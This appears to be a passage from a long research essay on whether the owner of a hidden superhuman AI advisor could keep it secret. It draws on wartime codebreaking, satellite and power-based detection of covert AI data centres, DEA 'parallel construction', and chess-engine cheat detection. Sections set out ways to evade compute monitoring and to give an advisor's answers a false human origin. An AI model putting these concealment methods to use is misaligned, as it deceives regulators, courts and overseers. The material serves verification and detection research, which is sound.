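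The Cipher Bureau, a small codebreaking office in New York headed by Herbert Yardley, was reading the telegrams between Tokyo and its delegates. On 28 November, Tokyo told the delegates to avoid a clash with the United States. It instructed them to try for a ratio of 6.5 and, if that failed, allowed them to accept six in return for limits on fortifications in the Pacific. Hughes now knew he only had to wait. Japan accepted six in December, and the United States agreed not to strengthen its bases in the Philippines and Guam.

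The treaty allowed the United States 525,000 tons of battleships and Japan 315,000. Japan's preferred ratio would have given it 52,500 tons more, or one and a half of the largest battleships the treaty permitted. Hughes might have won this concession without Yardley, because he had started with the same figure and Japan could hardly afford a naval race, but he learned from the decrypts that he could safely hold out.

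The Japanese delegates seem not to have realised during the talks that the Americans were reading their instructions. They had little reason to suspect it, since Hughes had announced his ratio before Tokyo's telegram and then refused to move, as a stubborn negotiator might have done without the intercepts. Dropping his demand to 6.5 the day after Tokyo authorised that figure would have looked more suspicious. An owner who uses an advisor to decide when to stand firm would have the same protection, because rivals would see no change in the owner's position.

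The bureau closed after the State Department withdrew its funding in 1929. Yardley, out of work and aggrieved, revealed its secret in 1931 by publishing *The American Black Chamber*, which included translated Japanese telegrams. The book caused a scandal in Japan over the Foreign Ministry's carelessness and sold more copies there than in the United States. Japan strengthened its ciphers, but it was already introducing a cipher machine, so nobody can say how much of the change was due to Yardley.

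Learning that its codes had been broken didn't protect Japan for long. American codebreakers solved that machine in the mid-1930s and its successor, known as Purple, in 1940. In spring 1941, German officials warned Japan that the Americans were reading its diplomatic messages. Japan tightened its procedures but kept using Purple. Yardley's book came out in 1931, years after the naval treaty took effect, so it couldn't undo what Hughes had gained. Meyer says German codebreakers told interrogators after the war that they knew nothing of the Allied effort against them, although they had inferred some things from the book and American newspapers.

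### Why the enemy kept finding other explanations

Radar was a good explanation for U-boat losses because it was partly true. German submarines carried receivers to detect radar, but the Allies switched to a shorter wavelength that the receivers couldn't pick up. The US Navy's *Battle of the Atlantic Volume 3* describes a long and desperate German search for the cause of the Allied successes that followed. Once the Germans had discovered the new radar, they could also attribute losses with other causes to it.

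The German U-boat command discounted codebreaking even when it had better evidence of it. In May 1943 it intercepted an Allied estimate that 10 to 15 U-boats were patrolling an area off Newfoundland, where there were 12. In its war diary, reproduced by the U-boat Archive, the command accepted only location by aircraft as the cause.

An American mistake in March 1944 gave the Germans an even better clue. A fleet commander sent out a very accurate estimate of one U-boat's position that came from Ultra, and the Germans apparently read it. They asked the U-boat's captain whether anyone had seen him. Nobody had, apart from two neutral sightings weeks earlier. But he had used his radio six days before, so the Allies might have taken a bearing on him.

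Pride also made the correct explanation hard to accept. The naval communications service judged the security of its own ciphers, and its experts thought Enigma had too many possible settings for anyone to search in time, though they knew some attacks were possible in theory. In 1944 a young lieutenant named Frowein took a few months to show how an enemy who could guess 50 letters of a message might recover the key. The navy ordered new rotors, but too late. Ratcliff's *Search for Security* concludes that the navy's investigators used flawed methods and refused to take rather obvious signs seriously.

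Secrecy kept German military organizations from sharing their best clues. After conquering Poland in 1939, the German army found decrypts proving that Polish codebreakers had read Enigma messages before the war. It changed some procedures but apparently never told the navy. The armed forces' high command didn't know about the 1943 warning from Washington. Meyer blames Hitler's 1940 order restricting secret information to those who needed it.

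German codebreakers also read the main Allied convoy cipher until June 1943. Another US Navy history, *Compromise of Allied Codes and Ciphers by German Naval Communication Intelligence*, describes how difficult this was to prove. But the Allies could see the stolen information in the U-boat messages they decrypted, while the Germans had no comparable view of what the Allies knew. The Allies also had specialist teams testing their own ciphers for flaws, according to Times Higher Education's *Misplaced trust in signal security*.

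Meyer questions whether the secret was as safe as its keepers believed. From 1943 the Germans often acted as if they knew that a large, mechanised effort to break Enigma was under way, yet they never made the simple changes that would have stopped it. He concludes that a source can survive an enemy's suspicion, so its survival doesn't prove that its cover worked. If rivals had not reacted to the advisor, its owner could not safely assume that they suspected nothing.

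### Where an advisor differs from a decrypt

A decrypt revealed only what somebody had written down. It could give Yamamoto's timetable or Tokyo's minimum terms, but not a decision that the enemy hadn't yet made or had sent by courier. People still had to work out what the facts meant. Beesly and colleagues give much of the credit to a few gifted analysts who pieced together scraps of information to predict Dönitz's next moves. They also recall that in 1942 Pound rejected a correct assessment that the battleship *Tirpitz* was still in port and ordered a convoy to scatter, with disastrous results.

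A superhuman advisor would supply judgment as well as information. Its owner might win by choosing better ground or building the right weapon years earlier, without turning up at a secret meeting point, and this would look more like good leadership than a leak. A rival could test for codebreaking by announcing a false meeting in a cipher it suspected was broken and watching who came, but the test might miss an advisor that relied on other evidence.

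Because Ultra came from the enemy's own messages, the Allies could often watch German suspicion develop. After attacks on refuelling points, American analysts searched the U-boat traffic for signs of alarm, and in March 1944 they followed the cipher crisis almost as it happened. The owner of a superhuman advisor would lose this important protection. The advisor could estimate how suspicious a rival had become, but its owner couldn't check the estimate without access to the rival's messages.

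Rivals would also find it harder to shut off an advisor than to shut off codebreaking. When the Germans introduced the Triton cipher, the Allies could no longer read U-boat messages in the Atlantic, although the Germans didn't know the Allies had been reading them. In December 1944 the Germans sent the orders for their Ardennes offensive by courier, kept radio silence and took the Allies by surprise. An advisor might have predicted the attack from rail movements and German habits. But if the Allies had kept anticipating German attacks after the Germans stopped transmitting their plans, the Germans could have ruled out a broken cipher and would have had to look for a traitor or for someone who could predict their actions.

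## Evidence of the machine itself: chips, power, buildings and people

A rival can look for the computers an advisor runs on instead of inferring its existence from profits or victories. People made, sold, installed and maintain those computers, and any of those people might keep records or talk. Most research on finding such computers comes from people who want governments to be able to enforce a treaty limiting AI, so it usually deals with inspectors searching for a state that is secretly training a new model. The same methods also apply to someone secretly using a finished model, but they work less well.

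### Counting the chips

Very few companies can make the specialised chips that advanced AI needs. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) notes that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the advanced processors, three firms make the fast memory that goes with them, and only ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. A rival with suppliers' records can therefore estimate how many chips exist, subtract those with known owners, and try to trace the rest.

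The research group Epoch AI used public information to trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. It attributed 1.12 million of the rest to China and 3.36 million to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of these too, leaving about a million unaccounted for, which they treat as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. But a chip with a known owner may still be hard to find. Epoch AI had located just 15% of the chips in specific buildings, although it looked only for large buildings.

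In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) prefer tracking chips from the factory to searching for data centres, because fewer than 20 factories make them. They would also look for large payments for chips and other equipment. Neither method helps much with chips that changed hands before anyone was keeping track.

### Finding the building

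Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, so a large data centre needs conspicuous cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten work out how visible this equipment would be for data centres of different sizes. They measure size in H100s, Nvidia chips introduced in 2022 that analysts use as a standard unit.

| Size in H100s | Steady power use | Cooling visible from outside | What a rival would have to tell it apart from |
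|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or a large water-cooled plant | 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide, plus heavy industry |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled units like those on hospitals and supermarkets | Somewhere between 1,325 and 30,000 data centres, plus those other buildings |
| 100 | 100 kW | Ordinary air conditioning on a 12-metre container | Millions of American businesses |

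Satellites appear to find data centres reliably above about 10 MW but may miss smaller ones. Cooling towers are a good clue at 10 MW because the chips would fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres, and few buildings that small have towers. But the threshold rests on one study, in which an image classifier found every data centre above 10 MW and missed all four of the smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller sites than the classifier could.

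Infrared images might help, since a working data centre stays at nearly the same temperature day and night. Satellite pictures also provide an independent check on building permits and company statements, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*.

A rival with access to grid data can look for heavy, steady electricity use. Scher and Thiergart put the power draw of 100,000 H100s at about 130 MW, which would be hard to overlook. But 5,000 H100s need only about 6 MW, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes, and a state might divide a large project among 20 sites of that size. Smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also use steady power, so the rival would find many false leads. An owner who generated electricity on site wouldn't appear in the grid data.

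Nearby sensors can pick up vibrations from cooling equipment, even underground, but Koopmanschap and Barten see them as a way to confirm suspicions about a particular site. Intercepting internet traffic reveals little, because the chips in a training cluster exchange most of their data inside the building. If the owner is actively hiding the site, Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out undiscovered facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, although they think the largest of these would be hard to conceal.

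### A data centre on the seabed

In *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) considered a hidden data centre with 100,000 H100s in sealed pods about 35 metres underwater. The chips and their supporting equipment would use around 150 MW.

Such a site could plausibly stay hidden once it was running. In most open coastal water, currents would disperse the heat before it noticeably warmed the surface. Satellite cameras and radar can't see the pods at that depth. An underwater microphone would probably have to be within 5 to 20 kilometres to detect the site, and the transformers' hum would resemble the noise of ships and wind farms.

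Building the site would be much harder to hide. The pods need pressure vessels, which only a few shipyards can make, and those yards are well known and visible to satellites. Only about 60 ships in the world lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of those can lay the heavy power cables required. These ships normally broadcast their positions, so one that switched off its transponder would attract attention.

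The chips would also need frequent repairs. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, training was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times in 54 days, about once every three hours. If interruptions rise in proportion to the number of chips, a cluster of 100,000 would have one every half hour. The owner could install spare equipment, at great expense, or keep sending ships, which satellites would see. Teague and colleagues think the chips would be easier to hide in a mine or an ordinary-looking industrial building.

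### A finished advisor needs far less hardware

The owner of a finished advisor needs far fewer than 100,000 chips to run it. Meta used 16,384 H100s to train a model with 405 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns during training). Stored at one byte each, the parameters take up 405 gigabytes. A standard server has eight H100s with a total of 640 gigabytes of memory, so one server can hold the whole model and answer questions with about 2,000 times fewer chips than Meta used for training.

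Scher and Thiergart's proposals imply a less extreme ratio. They suggest dividing chips into groups of 128 with very slow outside connections, so that each group could still answer text questions but couldn't usefully join a large training run. Meta used 128 times as many chips as one such group contains. At 1.3 kW per chip, 128 chips would draw about 170 kW, and eight would draw about 10 kW, as much as three or four electric kettles. A satellite couldn't find either group.

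A superhuman advisor might be much larger than Llama 3, and its owner might want many copies working on a problem at once. Running 100 copies of a model ten times that size would take 8,000 chips and about 10 MW, roughly the level at which satellites begin to be useful for detection. An owner could therefore avoid detection by asking fewer questions at a time or waiting longer for answers. Even 8,000 chips is less than 1% of the million that may be unaccounted for.

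Putting the machine on the seabed is also more practical for an owner who isn't training anything. Microsoft left 864 servers underwater for two years, and fewer than 1% failed. Those servers had no AI chips, but an advisor spread over many separate servers could lose a few and keep working. One 2 MW pod could run about 1,300 H100s at the power use Teague and colleagues assume.

Electricity use can also reveal what the chips are doing. During training they alternate between calculating and exchanging results, about once a second, and this rhythm appears in the building's power consumption. Answering questions produces no such rhythm. Kimpson, Baker and Graham used this rhythm to detect at least 96% of simulated training runs whose operators weren't trying to hide them (*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, 2026). They haven't tested the method on a real data centre, and it needs a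 power meter that the operator can't control. The method would not detect someone who had stolen a finished model and only asked it questions.

Rodriguez and Cox summarise Plan A, a proposed US–China agreement, which estimates that about 99% of AI computing power is in large data centres that governments could declare to each other. It argues that a covert project using smuggled chips couldn't keep up with open projects. That argument is reasonable for a race to build better models, but less reassuring for an advisor that is already far ahead. One per cent of 20.2 million chips is about 200,000, enough to run 25 advisors that use 8,000 chips each.

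### A known building with an unknown model

An AI company can hide an advisor in a publicly known data centre. According to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Epoch AI warns that even a perfect analysis of a building may not show who uses it or how much they use it, because AI companies rent computing power from firms such as Oracle and Amazon, sometimes under secret deals.

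*Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* suggests that an outsider might notice that a company has far more computing power than its public products could be using. They would need to know how many questions customers ask and how much computing each answer takes. The author expects this to be very hard, since a company with a secret lead could probably run its public models with unusually little computing power. An 8,000-chip advisor would occupy 8% of a data centre with 100,000 H100s, so an outsider whose estimate of the public workload was off by more than that could miss it.

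### The people who know

The number of people who know about an advisor may matter more than the number of chips. Suppose each person has a 1% chance of revealing the secret in any year, independently of the others. With 500 people, the chance of at least one leak within a year is over 99%. With ten people, it is just under 10% within a year and 63% over ten years.

Whistleblower programmes try to raise that 1%. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites the SEC's programme, which pays informants 10 to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out over $2 billion since 2010. He also suggests offering asylum to informants and their families. He estimates that tens of thousands of people are relevant to frontier AI development, few enough for an intelligence agency to watch for sudden career changes or disappearances.

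Baker, Kulp and colleagues note in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) that such programmes need no new technology, but that their effectiveness depends on the number and loyalty of the accomplices. Interviewing staff has a similar weakness, since some people lie well.

Foreign spies can look for evidence themselves rather than wait for an insider to volunteer it. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* describes how a state might spend years hacking a project's systems, trying to recruit its staff, and analysing its building's power use and electromagnetic emissions. Harris and Harris (2025), in *America's Superintelligence Project*, claim that Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated every leading American AI laboratory. They advise the US government on AI security, but the public version of their report is redacted, so outsiders can't easily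 check the claim. If they are right, the Chinese government might know about an American company's advisor from the start, even if the company hid it from customers and competitors.

### Would AI workers keep the secret?

*Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* argues that automation could make secrecy much easier. The author imagines a secret North Korean laboratory that monitors all staff conversations, gives frequent lie-detector tests and lets no one leave for years. Such measures are cruel and expensive to impose on people but cheap to impose on AI systems, which can't go home and whose memories the company can erase. The author expects that a very small team of scientists could direct thousands of AI workers, while other AI systems could watch the remaining employees for signs of a leak.

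One reviewer doubted that companies would reorganise this way, because they have habits and employees with their own preferences. The author thought this only slightly weakened the argument. A more serious difficulty is that the few people left would each know a great deal, so a spy would need to recruit only one of them. Hackers could also target the AI workers. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* reports Harris and Harris's warning that intruders could steal closely guarded models or spy on them. The author also conceded in a footnote that a company would need to be able to check whether its AI workers were doing what it asked.

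Scher thinks AI systems that do research are easy to copy and much harder to detect than human researchers, but that inspectors could monitor them intensively without raising the same legal and moral objections. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal, predicts that AI will flood the world with disinformation and make human informants more important.

An informant also has to persuade people. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* predicts that the public would dismiss an employee who announced that the company's AI could design bioweapons, because people have heard so much exaggeration about AI. A commenter replied that the employee should bring evidence, such as the model's research, activity logs or internal correspondence, and the author became somewhat more optimistic about whistleblowers. For a finished advisor, the best evidence might be dated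 predictions that later came true. A foreign intelligence service would be easier to convince than the public, since it could compare the informant's story with what it already knew.

### DeepSeek and the limits of counting hardware

A rival who finds every chip may still misjudge what the chips can do. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), a commentary by Arnold, criticises a proposal that the United States and China use threats of sabotage to deter each other from seeking AI dominance. For this to work, each country would need to know how far the other had got. Arnold argues that chips, computing power and data centres are poor guides to a country's progress, which also comes from better algorithms, new model designs and more efficient use of data.

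Arnold's main example is DeepSeek-R1, a model that a Chinese company released in January 2025. By his account, it cost considerably less than leading American models and needed much less infrastructure, and its developers partly credited better algorithms. Its release shook financial markets. Arnold quotes The Cipher Brief, a security publication, which reported that senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised. The publication took this as a sign that American intelligence had not warned them.

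The case supports Arnold's point about hardware but is weaker evidence about deliberate concealment, because DeepSeek wanted attention and released its model openly. If a company had tried to hide the same progress, people would presumably have been even more surprised when they found out. R1 also competed with the best American models rather than far surpassing them, so it can't show whether a much larger lead would have escaped notice.

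Better algorithms can also shrink the physical traces. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, a model that took 10,000 H100s to train in 2022 would take only about 1,000 in 2024, well below the size that satellites can reliably detect. Scher also reports that developers used fewer than eight H100s for about half of the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, although many ideas that look good in small experiments fail in large ones.

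Arnold also worries about the opposite mistake, in which the United States sees China stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud-computing service, concludes that China is about to build a superintelligence, and attacks. No one can tell the two plans apart by counting chips.

### A data centre and a winning streak

Physical evidence is more useful when a rival combines it with results. Suppose a rival initially gives a trading firm a 1 in 10,000 chance of having an advisor, then discovers that the firm owns an undeclared 10 MW data centre. If firms with an advisor are 50 times more likely to own one than firms without, the chance rises to about 1 in 200. The rival would then need to see about 490 of the firm's yes-or-no calls, rather than 690, to become confident that the firm had an advisor that was right 60% of the time.

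The discovery does more to distinguish an advisor from a leak. In the earlier example, a leak was a hundred times as likely as an advisor. A firm with a well-placed informant has no special need for a data centre, so the same factor of 50 would reduce the odds to two to one in favour of a leak.

The factor of 50 would be much too high if successful trading firms often own large data centres anyway. If half of them do, finding one can at most double the odds that a firm has a hidden advisor. For an AI company, the discovery would be almost no evidence, because every AI company has data centres. A rival would learn more from an informant inside the company or from results that the company's public models couldn't have produced.

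A rival can also use unusual results to decide where to search. A government could not inspect every business that uses 100 kW, but it could investigate one firm with an inexplicable record by getting a warrant, recruiting an employee or breaking into its network. Any of these methods might uncover an advisor running on a single server, which satellites would not detect.

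## Parallel construction: giving secret knowledge a presentable origin

A rival who finds a result suspicious will want to know how the owner achieved it. The owner can refuse to say, which looks bad, or prepare a second explanation in advance. American drug investigators call this parallel construction. They learn something from a secret source, find it again by an ordinary method, and present that as the start of the investigation. The reconnaissance flights that concealed Ultra in the Mediterranean served the same purpose.

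Parallel construction starts with a secret lead. It then needs a second route that could have produced the same knowledge, and a record that shows only that route. As few people as possible should know about both routes.

### From a secret tip to a traffic stop

The US Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) set up its Special Operations Division in 1994 to fight Latin American drug cartels. The division gives police across the country tips from intelligence intercepts, wiretaps, informants and telephone records. In August 2013 the Reuters journalists Shiffman and Cooke revealed that the DEA trained agents to hide where these tips came from. In one training document, the agency told them to leave the division out of reports, affidavits, testimony and even discussions with prosecutors, and to "recreate" the information by normal investigative techniques.

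A former agent said he would learn only that a certain vehicle would be at a certain truck stop at a certain time. State police would find an excuse to stop it, and a drug dog would search it. After the arrest, agents pretended the investigation had begun with the stop. In Democracy Now!'s *A Domestic Surveillance Scandal*, Shiffman described this as claiming an investigation starts at step two.

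A traffic stop makes a good second route because few drivers can go far without breaking some rule. The US Supreme Court allows an officer to stop a car for a genuine violation even if the officer's real motive is something else. Human Rights Watch's *Dark Side*, a 2018 report that drew on records from 95 criminal cases, describes police stopping suspects for speeding, weaving over a lane marking or having windows tinted too dark. In one extreme case, the government staged a traffic accident, a car theft and a high-speed chase to hide DEA surveillance. A federal appeals court ruled the ruse legal in 2007.

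The division also withheld some of its sources from the police it worked with, so officers could not reveal those sources in court. Arthur Rizer, a former prosecutor who worked there from 2010 to 2013, told Human Rights Watch that it tried to give police enough information to start an investigation, but not enough to know where everything came from.

Officials have given different accounts of how common the practice is. A senior DEA official told Reuters that agents used it every day, while Robert Litt, formerly the top lawyer for the director of national intelligence, told Human Rights Watch that it affected a small minority of criminal cases. Both could be right, because the United States has so many criminal cases. The DEA didn't track what happened to its tips, so it couldn't have settled the question. According to the commentary in emptywheel's *About the Reuters DEA Special Operations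 Division Story*, defence lawyers had known about the practice since the mid-1990s. If so, it continued for years after outsiders learned of it, because they still couldn't tell which cases involved it.

### What a judge never learns

The DEA's defenders said that parallel construction was legal and protected sources and methods. The Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General partly agreed in *A Review of the Drug Enforcement Administration's Use of Administrative Subpoenas* (2019). It found nothing inherently inappropriate in obtaining the same evidence again by other lawful means, and compared this to checking a confidential tip.

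The main legal objection is that parallel construction can hide evidence from the defence. American prosecutors must hand over evidence that could help the accused, and how an investigation really began might reveal entrapment, a mistake or an illegal search. The inspector general was troubled to find DEA training materials that said agents could not share some intelligence products with prosecutors, who then couldn't know what they ought to disclose. The DEA denied using parallel construction to avoid disclosure, but the inspector general did not try to verify this.

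California judge Elizabeth Laporte raised the problem in a 2013 drug case. She thought that if an illegal search led police to make a legal one, the illegality might taint the evidence. The prosecutor said this did not concern him at all. He relied on the independent-source doctrine, which lets courts admit evidence that police also obtained by a separate, lawful route.

In August 2026 Maryland's Supreme Court set out a test for this doctrine in *Founds v. State*, which The Daily Record's *Supreme Court of MD* (2026) summarises. If a search warrant application includes something police saw during an unlawful entry, a court can still admit what the search finds, but only if the entry did not prompt police to seek the warrant and the rest of the application is enough to justify the warrant.

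Judge Laporte's worry looks justified under that test, because in parallel construction the secret lead usually prompts the second search. But the test binds only Maryland's courts and matters only if the original source was unlawful. A defendant also has to know about that source to invoke the test, as Founds knew that officers had entered his apartment.

The DOJ Office of the Inspector General noted that the Justice Department and the DEA accepted all 16 of its recommendations, including a review of parallel construction and clearer training on the duty to disclose. The reforms did not stop police elsewhere from hiding their sources. A July 2026 SoylentNews article describes how Louisiana authorities arrested Randal Quran Reid in 2022 after facial-recognition software confused him with someone else. Reid spent nearly a week in jail on a warrant that attributed the identification to "a credible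 source", which shows that a false origin can also hide an unreliable source.

### The second copy of the Zimmermann telegram

In January 1917 Germany's foreign minister, Arthur Zimmermann, sent a telegram proposing an alliance with Mexico. If the United States entered the First World War, Mexico would fight on Germany's side and recover Texas, New Mexico and Arizona. British naval codebreakers, known as Room 40 after their office, intercepted the telegram and had read part of it by 17 January.

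Publishing Zimmermann's proposal might bring the United States into the war, but Britain had to keep the Germans from learning that Room 40 could read their diplomatic codes, and the Americans from learning that it was intercepting their diplomatic cable. President Woodrow Wilson had allowed German diplomats to send coded messages over that cable, and Zimmermann had used it to send the proposal to Washington.

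Reginald Hall, the head of British naval intelligence, realised that the German embassy in Washington must have forwarded the telegram to Mexico City by commercial telegraph. A British agent obtained a copy from the telegraph office there. This copy carried a later date than the original. It also used an older code, which Room 40 had largely solved, so the British could read more of the text.

On 23 February Britain gave the text to the American ambassador in London, explaining that it had a German codebook and routinely collected telegrams sent to Mexico. This explanation was true but left out the American cable. American officials then found the embassy's coded telegram in the Washington files of the telegraph company Western Union, and an American diplomat in London decoded it with British help. The US government could now say that its own people had decoded the telegram.

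Newspapers printed the telegram on 1 March with the date of the forwarded version. Two days later Zimmermann admitted sending it, which ended the argument about whether it was a forgery. Berlin suspected treachery in Mexico and questioned its staff there about who had handled the telegram, in messages that Room 40 read.

The disguise worked partly because it needed few lies. A second copy really existed, and the Germans could infer from its date that the leak probably happened after the telegram reached Washington. The disguise also had to work only once, like the coastwatcher story after the attack on Yamamoto.

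More than five weeks passed between Room 40's first reading and the meeting with the ambassador. The disguise caused only part of the delay, because Hall also waited to see whether Germany's submarine campaign, which began on 1 February, would bring the Americans into the war by itself. But an owner who wants to trade on a forecast might not have even five days to prepare a disguise.

### A human author for the advisor's answer

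An advisor's answer has only one source, so the advisor's owner has to create a second route to it, for example by steering people towards finding the answer themselves.

Suppose the advisor tells a drug company which of 1,000 plausible compounds will work. If the company announces the answer immediately, it will have no notebooks or failed experiments to show. It could instead give its chemists a shortlist of 50 compounds that includes the right one. If they test ten a week, they will find it in two or three weeks on average, compared with about a year if they tested all 1,000 in the same way. Their notebooks will be real, and they will believe they made the discovery. Like the police officer waiting for a particular car, they don't need to know who chose the target or why.

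The shortlists might still arouse suspicion if they succeed too often. A random selection of 50 compounds would include the right one 1 time in 20, and good chemists choose better than that, so a single success needs no explanation. Five in a row would happen by random selection only once in 3.2 million. The company could look less lucky by making the lists longer. With 500 compounds on each list, the chance of five successes in a row by random selection would be 1 in 32, but the average search would take 25 weeks, and the company would lose about half the time the advisor could have saved.

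Police can also arouse suspicion by seeming too lucky. Rizer told Human Rights Watch that when officers find 20 kilograms of drugs in a car, he doubts that they stopped it at random. One agent told Reuters that about 60% of the tips police received were accurate, so officers who relied on them must also have made fruitless stops, which look like ordinary police work. A superhuman advisor would be wrong less often, so its user would have fewer real failures to make the successes look ordinary.

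The owner could also have an analyst write a plausible line of reasoning after the advisor has given the answer. This takes hours instead of weeks, but the analyst knows that the credit is false. Colleagues who never saw the analyst working on the problem might know it too, and either they or the analyst could object.

A Florida prosecutor told Reuters that a DEA agent had falsely claimed a case began with an informant. When the prosecutor pressed for details, a supervisor admitted that the tip had come through the Special Operations Division from a National Security Agency intercept. The prosecutor was furious, lost confidence in the investigation and never filed charges. He was on the government's side and might have accepted the secret source if the agent had been honest about it.

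### Why a proof is easier to disguise than a hunch

Some answers are hard to find but easy to check. Suppose the advisor reveals that 8,051 is 83 × 97. Anyone can confirm this by multiplying. The owner's mathematician can then point out that 8,051 is also 90² − 7², which equals (90 − 7) × (90 + 7), and present this as the way the factors were found. The method is valid, and nobody can tell from it that the answer came first.

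Many proofs, computer programs and engineering designs work whether or not their supposed author created them, and a person who studies one for long enough can learn to explain and defend it. People already argue over how much an AI contributed to discoveries that a company openly credits to it, so an outsider would struggle to disprove a credible claim that a person made the discovery.

Parallel construction hides who found the answer but does little to hide how hard it was to find. A small firm that factored a 600-digit number of the kind used in encryption would astonish cryptographers whatever method it claimed. It works best for answers that a good human team might have found with some luck.

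A run of correct judgments is much harder to explain. Suppose the advisor predicts, without giving reasons, that a foreign minister will resign within a month. An analyst can supply reasons afterwards, such as poor health or a quarrel with the president. But many ministers with these problems stay in office, so the reasons don't justify much confidence in the prediction.

A rival who obtained the analyst's past reports could remove the conclusions and ask other experts to make the same calls from the reasons alone. If the experts were right 60% of the time and the analyst had been right 90% of the time, the written reasons would not explain the analyst's record. By the detection-time formula given earlier, about 20 independent calls would usually show this with evidence of 100 to 1. The difference might still come from the analyst's own unwritten knowledge, because experienced people often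 know more than they can put into words. A bad explanation therefore gives the rival a reason to keep looking, but doesn't prove that the owner has an advisor.

### Questions under oath

Most false origins are never seriously tested. Agents told Reuters they rarely worried about exposure in court because most drug defendants plead guilty before trial and never ask to see the evidence. Human Rights Watch found that when defendants did ask about secret sources, prosecutors often dismissed the request as speculation without saying whether such a source existed.

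A cover story can fail when a second record contradicts it. In New Mexico, an officer who didn't know he was being recorded mentioned a "whisper stop from DEA" to a dispatcher, and the remark came out at trial. An Arizona defendant learned the truth about his traffic stop only after his conviction, from records disclosed in a separate case in California. emptywheel's *DEA Likely Has More Than One Dragnet* (2015) discusses the prosecution of Shantia Hassanshahi for violating sanctions, in which an investigator dramatically changed his story about how he first identified the suspect. The public first learned of a secret database of telephone records through that case.

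A government can abandon a prosecution if continuing it might expose a secret source. Reuters reported that prosecutors sometimes dropped charges rather than risk exposing the Special Operations Division. Baltimore police used mobile-phone tower simulators more than 4,300 times between 2007 and 2015, under a secrecy agreement with the FBI that directed prosecutors to drop cases rather than reveal the device. The private owner of an advisor can settle a lawsuit, as Jane Street did, but can't stop a regulator's investigation or a criminal trial.

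Patents are particularly difficult because an American patent must name the people who conceived the invention. A federal appeals court ruled in 2022 that an AI system can't be an inventor, so an owner who patents the advisor's design has to name a human. A competitor who challenges the patent can demand dated records and question that person under oath. Chemists who worked from a shortlist could truthfully describe their experiments, though the competitor might ask who drew up the list. An analyst who only wrote up the advisor's answer would have to admit that or commit perjury.

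A suspicious investor or employer can test a human expert without going to court, by asking for new forecasts in a room with no outside contact. If the expert was right 90% of the time with the advisor but only 60% of the time alone, about 15 forecasts would usually be enough to expose the difference.

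## Chess engines: how little help is enough, and how much is detectable

In 1993 an unrated player calling himself John von Neumann drew with a grandmaster at the World Open in Philadelphia. A suspicious tournament director asked him to solve a simple chess puzzle, and the tournament disqualified him when he refused. Goldowsky's *How to Catch a Chess Cheater* lists this among the earliest notorious cases of suspected computer help.

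Chess engines are programs that choose moves, and the best ones can now easily beat the world champion. Tournaments forbid players to consult them. A player who secretly consults one is in much the same position as the owner of a hidden advisor, except that opponents see every move as well as every result. Researchers can therefore measure how much a given amount of advice helps and how likely a test is to detect it. An important difference is that detection is easier in chess because anyone can download an engine and see what it would have recommended, while the rivals of an owner with a unique advisor have no copy to consult.

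### How Regan tests a player's moves

FIDE, the international chess federation, tests for cheating with a method that Kenneth Regan began developing during the 2006 world championship match. Vladimir Kramnik was suspected of cheating in that match, and his opponent's manager published figures on how often Kramnik's moves matched the first choice of the engine Fritz. The figures proved very little, because nobody knew how often an honest champion's moves would match.

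Regan's method supplies that baseline. *Intrinsic Chess Ratings* (Regan and Haworth, 2011) used an engine to evaluate up to 50 possible moves in each position, then calculated how likely a player of a given strength was to choose each one. It measured strength by Elo rating, which is based on a player's past results. A player rated 1500 is past the beginner stage, and world champions are around 2800.

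Let δ be how much worse a move is than the best one. The unit is the value of a pawn, and an adjustment shrinks the differences when one side is far ahead. The model gives each move a weight

y = e^(−(δ/s)^c)

and converts the weights into probabilities by

p = p₀^(1/y)

where p₀ is the probability of the best move, chosen so that all the probabilities add up to 1. The number s measures how well a player notices small differences between moves, with lower values for better players. The number c measures how reliably the player avoids bad mistakes. Regan and Haworth found the values that fitted players at each rating.

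Suppose a position has only two legal moves and one is half a pawn worse. With the values of s and c that Goldowsky gives, a player rated 2700 has an 86% chance of choosing the better move, and a player rated 1900 has a 77% chance. One decision says little about who made it, so the test adds up many:

z = (actual matches − expected matches) / standard deviation

If the model predicts that a player will match the engine's move in half of 300 positions, the standard deviation is about 8.7 matches, so a player with 189 matches instead of 150 has a z-score of 4.5. A similar score based on the size of the player's errors makes it harder to avoid detection by choosing the engine's second-best moves.

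Regan also converts a set of moves into an Intrinsic Performance Rating, the Elo rating at which such moves would be typical. This rating is easier to understand than a z-score but less reliable for a small number of moves, and Regan says it has no forensic standing.

The test works well against players who rely heavily on an engine. Borislav Ivanov, a Bulgarian rated barely 2200, beat four grandmasters at a Croatian tournament in 2012. Regan calculated a z-score of 5.09 for Ivanov, which an unaided player of the same strength would reach less than once in five million attempts. Ivanov later refused to let officials inspect his shoes, and the Bulgarian federation suspended him for four months.

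### Honest players with high scores

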